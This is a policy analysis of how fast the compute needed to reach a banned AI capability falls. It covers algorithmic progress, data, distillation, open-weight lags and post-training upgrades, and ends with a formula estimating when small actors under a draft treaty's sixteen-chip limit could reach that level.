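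Most of the smaller changes each saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than their separate results suggested. Four improvements to the Transformer since 2017 would have cut compute 3.55-fold if their effects had multiplied, but the measured reduction was only 1.33-fold. Estimates that multiply the gains from separate inventions are therefore likely to be too high.

The Transformer, by contrast, was a scale-dependent improvement, meaning a change in method that saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs. A Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP matched an LSTM trained with 7.9 times as much compute. At about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the ratio was 29. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI quotes, gave 6.3 and 26.

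Gundlach and colleagues identify one other large improvement of this kind, a better way to divide a fixed training budget between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any budget increase on size. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that size and text should grow together. Following the 2020 advice wasted little compute in small runs but more and more in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from the better division using published formulas rather than experiments.

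At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the savings are

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400.

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total averages about 2.1-fold a year over eleven years. This total is smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study found, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small inventions may explain the difference.

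The 352-fold figure for the Transformer extrapolates a trend from small models across more than four orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models they trained had about 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight old chips. To test how much the extrapolation matters, they made the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller while holding the results at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total saving then ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Over eleven years, that is between 1.8-fold and 2.6-fold a year, so the yearly rate varies much less than the total, at least if the trends continue as straight lines.

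Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes a second experiment. Two experimenters took a published model recipe and a published training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with the combinations in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 1.57 a year. This is close to the 1.5-fold yearly fall in the operations needed to match GPT-2, whose training run was about a hundred times larger.

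### How the estimates compare

The table gives each estimate as the factor by which the required compute falls in a year. The intervals come from different calculations, so their widths are not comparable. The figures for 2024 and for Whitfill and his co-authors are as listed by Epoch AI.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
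| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | mostly pre-training | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main result | most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Same study | most efficient models | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Same study, lines on a graph | cheapest model in each capability band | 10 | 2 to 400 across bands |
| Same study, plain regression | all models | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Scher (2025), from the data | cheapest model at each score | 16 to 60 | 2 to 30,000 across scores |
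| Scher (2025), own view | catch-up | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Anson Ho (2026), best guess | all training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues (revised 2026) | pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 if the trends differ by 25% more or less |
| Dwarkesh (2026) | pre-training of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The choice of rate matters a great deal, because a tenfold fall in the required compute takes five years if the requirement falls by a factor of 1.57 a year, two years at a factor of 3, one year at 10 and about nine months at 20.

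Part of the difference comes from post-training, which the low estimates leave out. Early reasoning models, for instance, matched ordinary models with about ten times their pre-training compute on some science and mathematics tests. But a one-off gain does not establish a yearly rate, and Anson Ho says there is too little public data on post-training compute to work one out. He used his judgement to account for post-training in his guess of 10, and he warns that the guess might change from one day to the next.

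The rates of 16 and above are better treated as a bad case than as the likely outcome under a ban. They depend on benchmark scores that developers may have tuned for, on short series of models, and on catch-up aided by stronger models. The lowest rates are too low, because they come from small models trained on published recipes and leave out what developers keep secret or do after pre-training. That leaves a range of roughly 2 to 10, and the available evidence is too weak to narrow it much.

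### Whether better data did most of the work

If the compute needed for a given capability fell 10-fold a year, it would have fallen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024. Anson Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two designs don't differ that much. Two possible explanations are scale-dependent improvements and better training data.

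*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement that compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add large amounts of text written by other models for training, often aimed at the tasks the developers want to do well on. Epoch AI adds that the leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. Beren concedes that new methods have contributed more since about 2025, citing changes to model architecture and the spread of Muon, the training rule that came out of the GPT-2 speedrun.

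In Dwarkesh's experiment at 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and replacing the model recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. If these gains were independent, making both changes would have reduced compute 44-fold. The actual reduction was about 15-fold, so the two improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern among design changes.

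Gundlach and colleagues also judge data to be less important, with most web datasets within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. The disagreement probably comes from how the data gain is measured. Loss is a poor way to compare training texts, as nanochat's change of dataset showed, and Gundlach and colleagues did not run data experiments. Benchmarks are a workable way to compare them, but scores may be higher for text that resembles the questions, as may have happened with ClimbMix. The Pile, a 2020 collection with many patents, court opinions and scientific papers, did worse in the Dwarkesh experiment than a much smaller set of ordinary web pages, but it might have done better on a test of patent law. The size of the data gain therefore depends on the capability, and nobody has measured it for the kind a government would ban.

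If better data caused most of the fall in training compute, the fall may slow. Nearly all the texts in the experiment were selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and better selection from a fixed stock of text can achieve only so much. It is not yet known whether text written by models can extend that stock. But the gains already made from better data are permanent, because anyone can keep the published datasets after a ban begins.

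### Whether the fall slows as the required compute shrinks

If most savings grow with scale, they should also shrink as the compute needed for the banned level falls. The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues show how strong this effect could be. They describe each design's error by the formula

loss − 1.9 = A × F^(−α),

where 1.9 is the error that no design can remove and A is a constant. The exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's saving is proportional to C^0.28, where C is the compute that the older design needs. Each tenfold increase in C thus raises the saving by a factor of about 1.9, and each tenfold decrease lowers it by as much.

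Suppose a banned capability level requires 10^25 FLOP when the ban begins, and someone invents a method with this profile that cuts the requirement 100-fold at that scale, to 10^23 FLOP. A second invention with the same profile would then cut it only about 28-fold, and a third about 11-fold. Real inventions would have different profiles, but the example shows how the requirement keeps falling, but by smaller factors each time.

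*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research group Forethought, applies the point to the draft treaty. The first version of Gundlach's results implied that the compute needed halved about every 7 months (a 3.3-fold fall per year) when training compute rose as it did historically, but about every 13 months (a 1.9-fold fall per year) when training compute was held at 10^18 FLOP. Even that slower rate came almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer, which everyone has already made and which therefore would not recur under a ban that began today. Forethought concludes that the treaty's assumed 3-fold fall is too fast for a world that limits training runs.

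Gundlach and colleagues also point out that measured efficiency growth depends on the baseline. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which only a few parts of the network work on each token. The efficiency of these models seems to grow by 63% a year as developers scale them up if the baseline is the LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because they are twice as efficient as one at every size. An estimate of C under a ban has to start from the best method known when the ban begins, which already includes most of the historical gains.

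The evidence for a slowdown is suggestive at best. Studies of small models find slow progress, at 1.57-fold a year up to 10^19 FLOP and perhaps 20-fold over a decade at 10^16. But those studies also leave out post-training and use different tests from the studies that find faster progress, so scale may not be the reason. Comparing capability levels within one dataset is a better test. If savings grew strongly with scale, the compute needed for the most demanding levels should fall fastest. Ho and colleagues examined ten capability bands. The compute needed fell 5-fold and 3-fold a year for the two easiest bands, 400-fold and 300-fold for two in the middle, and 2-fold for the two hardest. Scher's levels show no clear pattern either. These data don't support scale dependence, but they are too noisy to rule it out.

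Better data may even have the opposite effect. A small model has less capacity to spare for useless text than a large one, so careful filtering probably helps more in small training runs. Forethought cites a study in which filtering stopped helping once the compute was large enough. If that holds generally, gains from data would grow as the required compute shrinks and would offset some of the slowdown.

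Researchers also disagree about how many improvements depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant 2-fold saving. Forethought cites one study with an estimate of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another with an estimate of 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the saving grows with compute. The two estimates don't fit together well, but if either is roughly right, the share of progress that depends on scale is larger than 88%.

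A limit on training runs might also keep researchers from discovering new methods of this kind, because they look unimpressive in small experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* observes that DeepSeek's most effective innovations worked best at scale, and argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. One reply to the paper objects that the three largest advances the paper identifies all began at tiny scale. The Transformer supports this objection. In Gundlach's experiments it was already clearly ahead at 10^15 FLOP, about a billionth of the training compute that the draft treaty would prohibit, so the treaty's limit would not have kept anyone from discovering it.

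If compute savings grow with scale, the compute needed to reach a banned level of capability would fall fastest in the early years, while it is still far above the legal limit, and more slowly as it nears the limit. A regulator who extended the early trend in a straight line would expect the limit to fail sooner than it does.

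## Cheaper routes to the same capability, and which of them a ban would close

In an open market, a developer who wants to match a stronger model can read how others trained theirs, train on the stronger model's answers, or download a rival's weights and improve them. Each route saves training compute, so the observed catch-up rates include some of those savings. A ban would close only some of these routes, and which ones depends mostly on whether anyone has already built a model at the banned level.

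### Published methods and what they leave out

According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek disclosed more than most companies do, publishing the weights and detailed reports on its methods, which included a mixture of experts, a compressed memory of earlier text, and less precise arithmetic. In January 2025 it also described how it had turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model, by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers a program could check.

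Reports like these seldom cover the training data. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published two changes to the architecture of its 2026 model Kimi K3 but disclosed neither its datasets nor its training methods, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot claims its new design and recipes together made training about 2.5 times as efficient. If better data accounts for most of the fall in training compute, as Beren argues, outsiders may be able to copy only the smaller part of such a gain.

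Scholars of weapons programmes have long argued that documents alone do not transfer a technology. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed bomb designers, who said their work depended on judgement that took years to learn from older colleagues. Such tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down, would help explain why Britain took more than five years to build its first bomb, although the Manhattan Project had taken about three and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and the designers left no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. A later programme would have to reinvent much of the work.

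Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar case for biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). In one of her examples, a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk took years to produce an anthrax weapon, even though it had the written procedures and experienced staff from the site that had developed the weapon. She also argues that secrecy makes such failures more likely, because people who aren't allowed to talk freely about their work learn little from one another.

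In AI, the history of reasoning models supports only part of this argument. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret, but several companies had their own versions within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, and repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement.

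DeepSeek's published account of R1 left gaps too. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University report that the basic method brought a model with 32 billion weights to only 30% on AIME, an American mathematics contest, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of the same size. The team raised the score to 50% with four changes, which it published with code and data about two months after R1's release.

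AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. An academic group that knew only the outline of its design built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the group used about half the training compute.

Knowledge really was missing in both cases, but skilled people recovered most of it in months. Software probably depends less on tacit skill than weapons work does, since a published program already contains the steps and a failed experiment uses only computing time. But these followers also had advantages that a ban would remove. They could rent chips and discuss their results openly, and they knew that what they were trying to build already worked, which justified funding a long series of failures.

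Developers still have to run experiments even when they can read published research. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), two Chinese companies that are free to copy published work, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A hidden group would need enough unmonitored compute for both.

A ban leaves existing papers and programs in circulation, and those alone gave the GPT-2 speedrun a 6.7-fold speed-up. But if nobody has reached the banned level, no paper describes the last steps to it, and governments could restrict new publications. A lack of tacit knowledge would then slow a hidden group more than it slowed the open reproductions of reasoning models, though nobody has measured by how much.

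### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Originally, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. These contain more information than the single token that followed. Companies that sell access to a model usually hide most of these probabilities, so outsiders collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them, with the same loss, −ln *p*, as in ordinary training. This saves compute because the answers contain solutions that the teacher's developer had to find through compute-intensive trial and error.

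One early example is DistilBERT, which the company Hugging Face distilled in 2019 from Google's language model BERT. People often credit it with 97% of the capability for 3% of the compute. The 97% is its score on a set of language tests as a share of BERT's. The 3% seems to come from a comparison with Facebook's RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT that took about 24,600 chip-hours to train, while DistilBERT took about 720. Neither figure is much evidence about present-day models, which do far more than BERT could.

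DeepSeek's distillation of R1 is a more useful case. The company used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. The table shows each model's test scores and total training compute, including the compute Alibaba had already used. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The compute figures for R1 and the Qwen model with 14 billion weights are Epoch AI's estimates, and the other three assume that compute grows in proportion to model size.

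| Model | Weights used per token | Total training compute (FLOP) | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 4.0 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | about 3.7 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | about 0.8 × 10^24 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | about 0.2 × 10^24 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

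The distillation itself took very little compute. At six operations per weight per token, one pass through the examples takes the 32-billion-parameter model 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP. A set of 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could do that in less than a day. If the student's earlier training is included, though, it took nearly as much compute as its teacher and scored lower. The 14-billion-parameter model took 2.5 times less compute than the teacher but scored ten to twelve percentage points lower. Distillation therefore takes almost no compute for someone who already has a capable student model, but it helps much less if they have to train the student first.

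Distillation's compute saving looks larger when measured against what an undistilled model needs for the same score. Epoch AI finds a several-fold saving on GPQA and a saving of a hundredfold or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. This gap suggests that distilled models pick up particular skills more easily than general ability. For broad capability, Epoch AI guesses from weak evidence that the saving is several-fold but probably less than tenfold. Some of that evidence comes from Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, although distillation was only part of its training method.

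A ban on a narrow capability such as hacking has to account for the larger savings from distillation, because a criminal group won't mind if its model is bad at everything else. Distillation saves less compute for the very broad ability that a ban on superintelligence covers.

A diplomatic dispute arose in 2026 over how much Chinese companies had gained from distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distil R1.

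In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of making distilled data the core of their work. The agencies also said DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of such data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry rejects the charge of copying and says distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

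The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much capability the companies gained from them. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times, a US official calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work say that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and public evidence can't settle how much distillation contributed.

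Distillation needs a teacher model whose answers a student model can learn from. If a ban begins before any model has reached the banned level, students can learn only from permitted models, which can't demonstrate the banned capability. If it begins afterwards, the government can order companies to shut the teachers down, but people will still have the answers they already collected, and a hundred billion tokens of text fit on an ordinary hard disk.

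Companies can also restrict access to their strongest models without a ban. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation. That seems right for companies that want to keep up with the newest models, but a group that wants one fixed capability may need to copy it only once.

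A forecaster should therefore assume a lower catch-up rate if a ban leaves no teacher model to distill from. If the compute needed for a given capability level falls tenfold in the year after a model first reaches it, and distillation accounts for a factor of three, the fall without a teacher would be about 3.3-fold. The factor of three is illustrative, because nobody has separated the effect of distillation from the other causes of the observed rates.

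### Open weights

Someone who downloads a model at the banned level has the capability without training anything, so the training cost C is no barrier to them. How long a ban can hold then depends on how soon an open-weight model reaches that level after the first closed one.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This criterion is lenient because an open model can count as having caught up even if its estimated score is somewhat lower. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag is six months. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months.

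*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking. The strongest open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks on whole networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on hacking.

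These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, perhaps because developers tune open models to the public tests. Part of the difference may arise because testers hire outside companies to run the open models, and those companies sometimes run them badly. The evidence for 2026 reasonably supports a lag of four to eight months.

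A government that first sees a dangerous capability in a closed model thus has a few months to ban it before an equally capable model is likely to appear for download. Most treaties take longer to negotiate. The lag could change, however, because it depends on companies choosing to publish their weights. Meta championed open release in 2024 but kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private in April 2026. A government could extend this lag by forbidding the release of weights for models near the banned capability level while it negotiates the full ban.

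There are fewer ways to control a model once its weights are released. AISI points out that anyone can copy the weights, remove their safeguards and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. Running them is also cheap. At list prices, one of AISI's longest simulated attacks cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model was also the weakest of the three. Open-weight models are also used across borders. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American companies already build products on Chinese ones.

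Open-weight models below the banned level also matter, because developers can build on them without repeating their training. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which anyone may download, with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost six times the amount that the draft treaty would prohibit for a new run. A hidden developer can still start from this model even if governments forbid further runs of that size.

### Upgrading a permitted model

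The owner of a finished model can make it more capable by training it further, on selected examples or on problems whose answers a program can check. They can also connect it to tools, such as software that runs the code it writes. Finally, they can use more computing power when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which predates reasoning models. For each technique, they estimated how many times more training compute would have been needed to produce the same improvement. The estimates were typically 5 to 30 times on tests that suited the technique, and any further training usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original run.

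DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1 is a modern comparison. V3 scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142, while estimated training compute rose by only about a fifth, from 3.3 to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Differently sized models from the same family indicate how much compute those nine points would otherwise have required. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 2 gained eight points from a fivefold increase in compute, and the first Qwen models gained six from a 2.5-fold increase. At those rates, nine points would have taken 4 to 6.5 times the compute, near the bottom of the 2023 range. The comparison is crude because the two families are older and smaller than V3, the scores are uncertain by several points, and part of R1's gain comes from the long reasoning it writes when it runs.

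Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a more recent and more worrying example. It kept the base model of GLM-5.2 from two months earlier, and the company wrote in August 2026, "Scaling post-training is all we did" (quoted in noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned the model rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking.

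But GLM-5.3's gain may be larger than someone could get with a permitted model alone. The US agencies accuse Z.ai of having extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. If the company used those tokens in post-training, part of the gain came from stronger models that a ban would remove.

More computing at run time can also greatly improve a model's results without further training. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded on half of the hacking tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens each, the task length at which it succeeded half the time rose to 10.5 hours. Some of the increase may be luck, because only the failed tasks were rerun. A larger budget also doesn't always help. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2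 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 of 32 steps, then stalled before using all its tokens.

Upgrades can make a compute threshold look safer than it is. Suppose a government estimates from released models that the banned level takes 10^25 FLOP, and sets the limit at 10^24. If further upgrades are worth a tenfold increase in training compute, a hidden developer can reach the banned level with a model trained at the legal limit. C ought to include upgrades, but a regulator will overestimate it if the released models had less post-training or a smaller run-time budget than a determined group would give them. Adjusting for the full factor of 5 to 30 would overcorrect, because current models already use many of these techniques.

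A test that defines the banned level should therefore allow generous computing at run time and a serious attempt at further training. AISI says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it did not optimise its set-up for them.

A ban would do little to close this route, because permitted models stay in use and running one for a forbidden purpose takes the same kind of computing as running it for a lawful one. Further training is easier to control when it is large. Training R1 from V3 took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would keep 16 H100s busy for about 17 months, and training a model of that size needs far more memory than those chips have. Smaller upgrades, like the distilled Qwen models, fit easily on 16 H100s. How much a hidden developer could gain from them depends on how close the permitted models already are to the banned level.

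### Banning a capability before or after it exists

A ban on superintelligence would begin before anyone has the capability, so a hidden group would have to be the first to develop it, without a teacher model to distill or weights to copy. Better methods developed for permitted models may still reduce the compute needed.

A ban on the hacking ability of the strongest models of 2026 would come after those models had been built and used. Staff at the companies that built them would know how to build such models again, and customers would have kept the models' outputs. If only a few companies held the weights, inspectors could focus on those companies and try to account for every copy. Once an open-weight model had the same ability, governments could only police the running of its copies.

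The table assumes that existing papers and permitted open-weight models remain available under the ban.

| Route | Size | What it depends on | Ban begins before any model reaches the level | Ban begins afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | 6.7-fold from directly imported ideas in the GPT-2 speedrun; unmeasured for large models | papers, code, skilled staff and compute for experiments | remains, but nobody has described the last steps | remains, and people know that the level is reachable |
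| Distillation | several-fold for broad ability; a hundredfold or more on one narrow test | a stronger teacher, or a stored collection of its answers | closed at the banned level; permitted models can still teach up to their own level | new copying ends if the teachers are shut down; stored answers remain |
| Open weights at the banned level | removes the whole training cost | a developer who publishes the weights, about four to eight months after the first closed model in 2026 | closed, unless someone breaks the ban and publishes | closed only if the ban comes before release; published copies remain |
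| Upgrading a permitted model | 5- to 30-fold in the 2023 survey; roughly 4- to 6.5-fold from V3 to R1 | a permitted model close enough to the banned level, and computing for further training or heavier use | remains | remains, with stored answers as possible training data |

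## Calculating when small actors can reach the banned level

To turn a catch-up rate into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how much training compute it takes to reach the banned level today and how much a hidden developer could gather for one run. If the level takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, sixteen H100 chips would be enough after about 3 years if the requirement falls 10-fold a year, or about 11 years if it falls 2-fold. A hidden group with more chips would get there sooner, and inspectors might never reach a developer with only sixteen.

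### The formula

Let C be the least compute that reaches the banned level today, and suppose it falls by a constant factor *a* each year. After *t* years it is C ÷ a^t. An actor who can gather U operations reaches the level once C ÷ a^t has fallen to U, which gives

years = ln(C ÷ U) ÷ ln a.

The **starting compute, C,** should come from the most efficient model known to have reached the level, which is often not the first or best-known one. The forecaster should then lower C to allow for lucky runs and upgrades after training. If no model has reached the level, C is a guess, and it is better to try several values than to rely on one.

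When C is already below U, the formula gives a negative number, meaning the actor can reach the level now. AlphaFold, for example, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues, and sixteen H100s could supply that in under five hours.

**Available compute, U,** is chips × speed × time, as before, multiplied by utilisation. The chips counted should be the largest set that could run undetected, which may be much larger than the set the law allows.

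The **yearly factor, *a***, should cover only the savings that would continue under the ban. The evidence on larger models supports a range of roughly 2 to 10, and the lower half is more plausible if the ban leaves no stronger model to distil from.

The formula gives the date on which the actor could start the final run, so a one-year run produces the model a year after that date. A longer run supplies more compute but commits the developer to the methods known when the run began. The run length that produces a model soonest is 1 ÷ ln a years, which is about two years at a factor of 1.6, eleven months at 3 and five months at 10. The examples below assume a one-year run in every case, which produces the model at most half a year later than the best length would.

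### Sixteen chips and a gap of 2,500

Sixteen H100s is the number that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. With 16-bit numbers, an H100's peak speed is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, half the 8-bit figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At 40% utilisation, a year of running supplies

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The treaty's estimate of two years to reach 10^24 FLOP implies 2.5 times the annual compute assumed in this section. The chips could reach that rate with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. At that rate, small actors would reach the banned level about ten months sooner if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year.

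Suppose the banned level takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the ban begins. That is fifty times the 10^25 FLOP that GPT-4 was probably the first model to exceed. The gap is then

5 × 10^26 ÷ 2 × 10^23 = 2,500,

and its natural logarithm is 7.82. At a factor of 3 a year, whose logarithm is 1.10, the gap closes in 7.82 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 7 years. It closes in about 17 years at 1.6, 3.4 at 10, 2.6 at 20 and 1.9 at 60.

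### Changing the assumptions

The table repeats the calculation with other inputs. Each figure is the number of years until sixteen chips are enough to start the run. The figures illustrate how the formula behaves and are not forecasts.

| Assumption | 1.6 a year | 3 a year | 10 a year | 20 a year | 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, constant rate | 16.6 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
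| Starting compute of 10^26 FLOP | 13.2 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, rate declines as compute shrinks | never | never | 9.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, constant rate, actor's chips double in speed every two years | 9.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, declining rate and faster chips | 17.7 | 11.5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Lowering the starting compute to a fifth takes 3.4 years off the slowest case but less than six months off the fastest. An error in the starting compute matters less when the requirement is falling quickly, because a few months of progress lower the requirement by as much as the error.

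The declining rate uses the profile that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer, whose saving grows in proportion to C^0.28. If each year's improvements have this profile and the first year's cut the requirement tenfold, the reduction shrinks to 5.2-fold in the second year, 3.3-fold in the third and only 1.2-fold in the ninth. If the first year's reduction is only threefold, the total reduction can never exceed about 50-fold. The requirement then settles at 10^25 FLOP, and sixteen chips of today's speed never reach the banned level.

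That result depends heavily on the assumption that all future improvements resemble the Transformer. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, K = s ln F + b, progress would depend on scale if better methods raised the slope s instead of b. They note this possibility but leave its measurement to future work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a ceiling set by training compute, so capability stalls if compute stops growing. But it also points out that researchers under a lasting limit might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The limit could therefore change the direction of research, and a rate fitted to the years of rapid compute growth would then be a poor guide that could be either too high or too low.

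To include better hardware, let U grow by a factor *h* each year:

years = ln(C ÷ U) ÷ (ln a + ln h).

If the price performance of AI chips keeps doubling about every two years, *h* is about 1.4 for someone who keeps spending the same amount on the newest chips. These chip improvements shorten the time to reach the banned level by less than six months if better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 a year, and by seven years if the factor is 1.6. If the factor declines over time, a small actor reaches the level only with newer chips, and late. For very small training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that ten years of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in that time. A ban that keeps new chips from unmonitored buyers would therefore gain the most time if algorithms improve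 slowly.

The yearly factor usually matters most of the three inputs, because the other two enter only through their logarithm. With everything else as in the first row, changing the factor from 10 to 2 lengthens the wait from 3.4 years to 11.3. At a factor of 3, the starting compute would have to be about 6,000 times higher to add the same 7.9 years. An estimate of C is unlikely to be that far off for a capability that several models already have. For superintelligence it could be, and in that case the guess about C matters as much as the yearly factor.

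### From one actor to many

A ban fails once any hidden actor reaches the banned level, and the first to do so is unlikely to be the one with the fewest chips. Pilz and colleagues describe how a capability X comes within reach of three groups in turn as efficiency improves. Large compute investors, the first group, spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, have substantial budgets but do not try to lead. Individuals, academics and small collectives have little to spend.

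The date formula describes this access effect for one actor at a time. To count the actors at each budget, we need to know who has the chips.

AI computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which convert other chips by their peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total near 20 million at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) had reported more than 15 million in January. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

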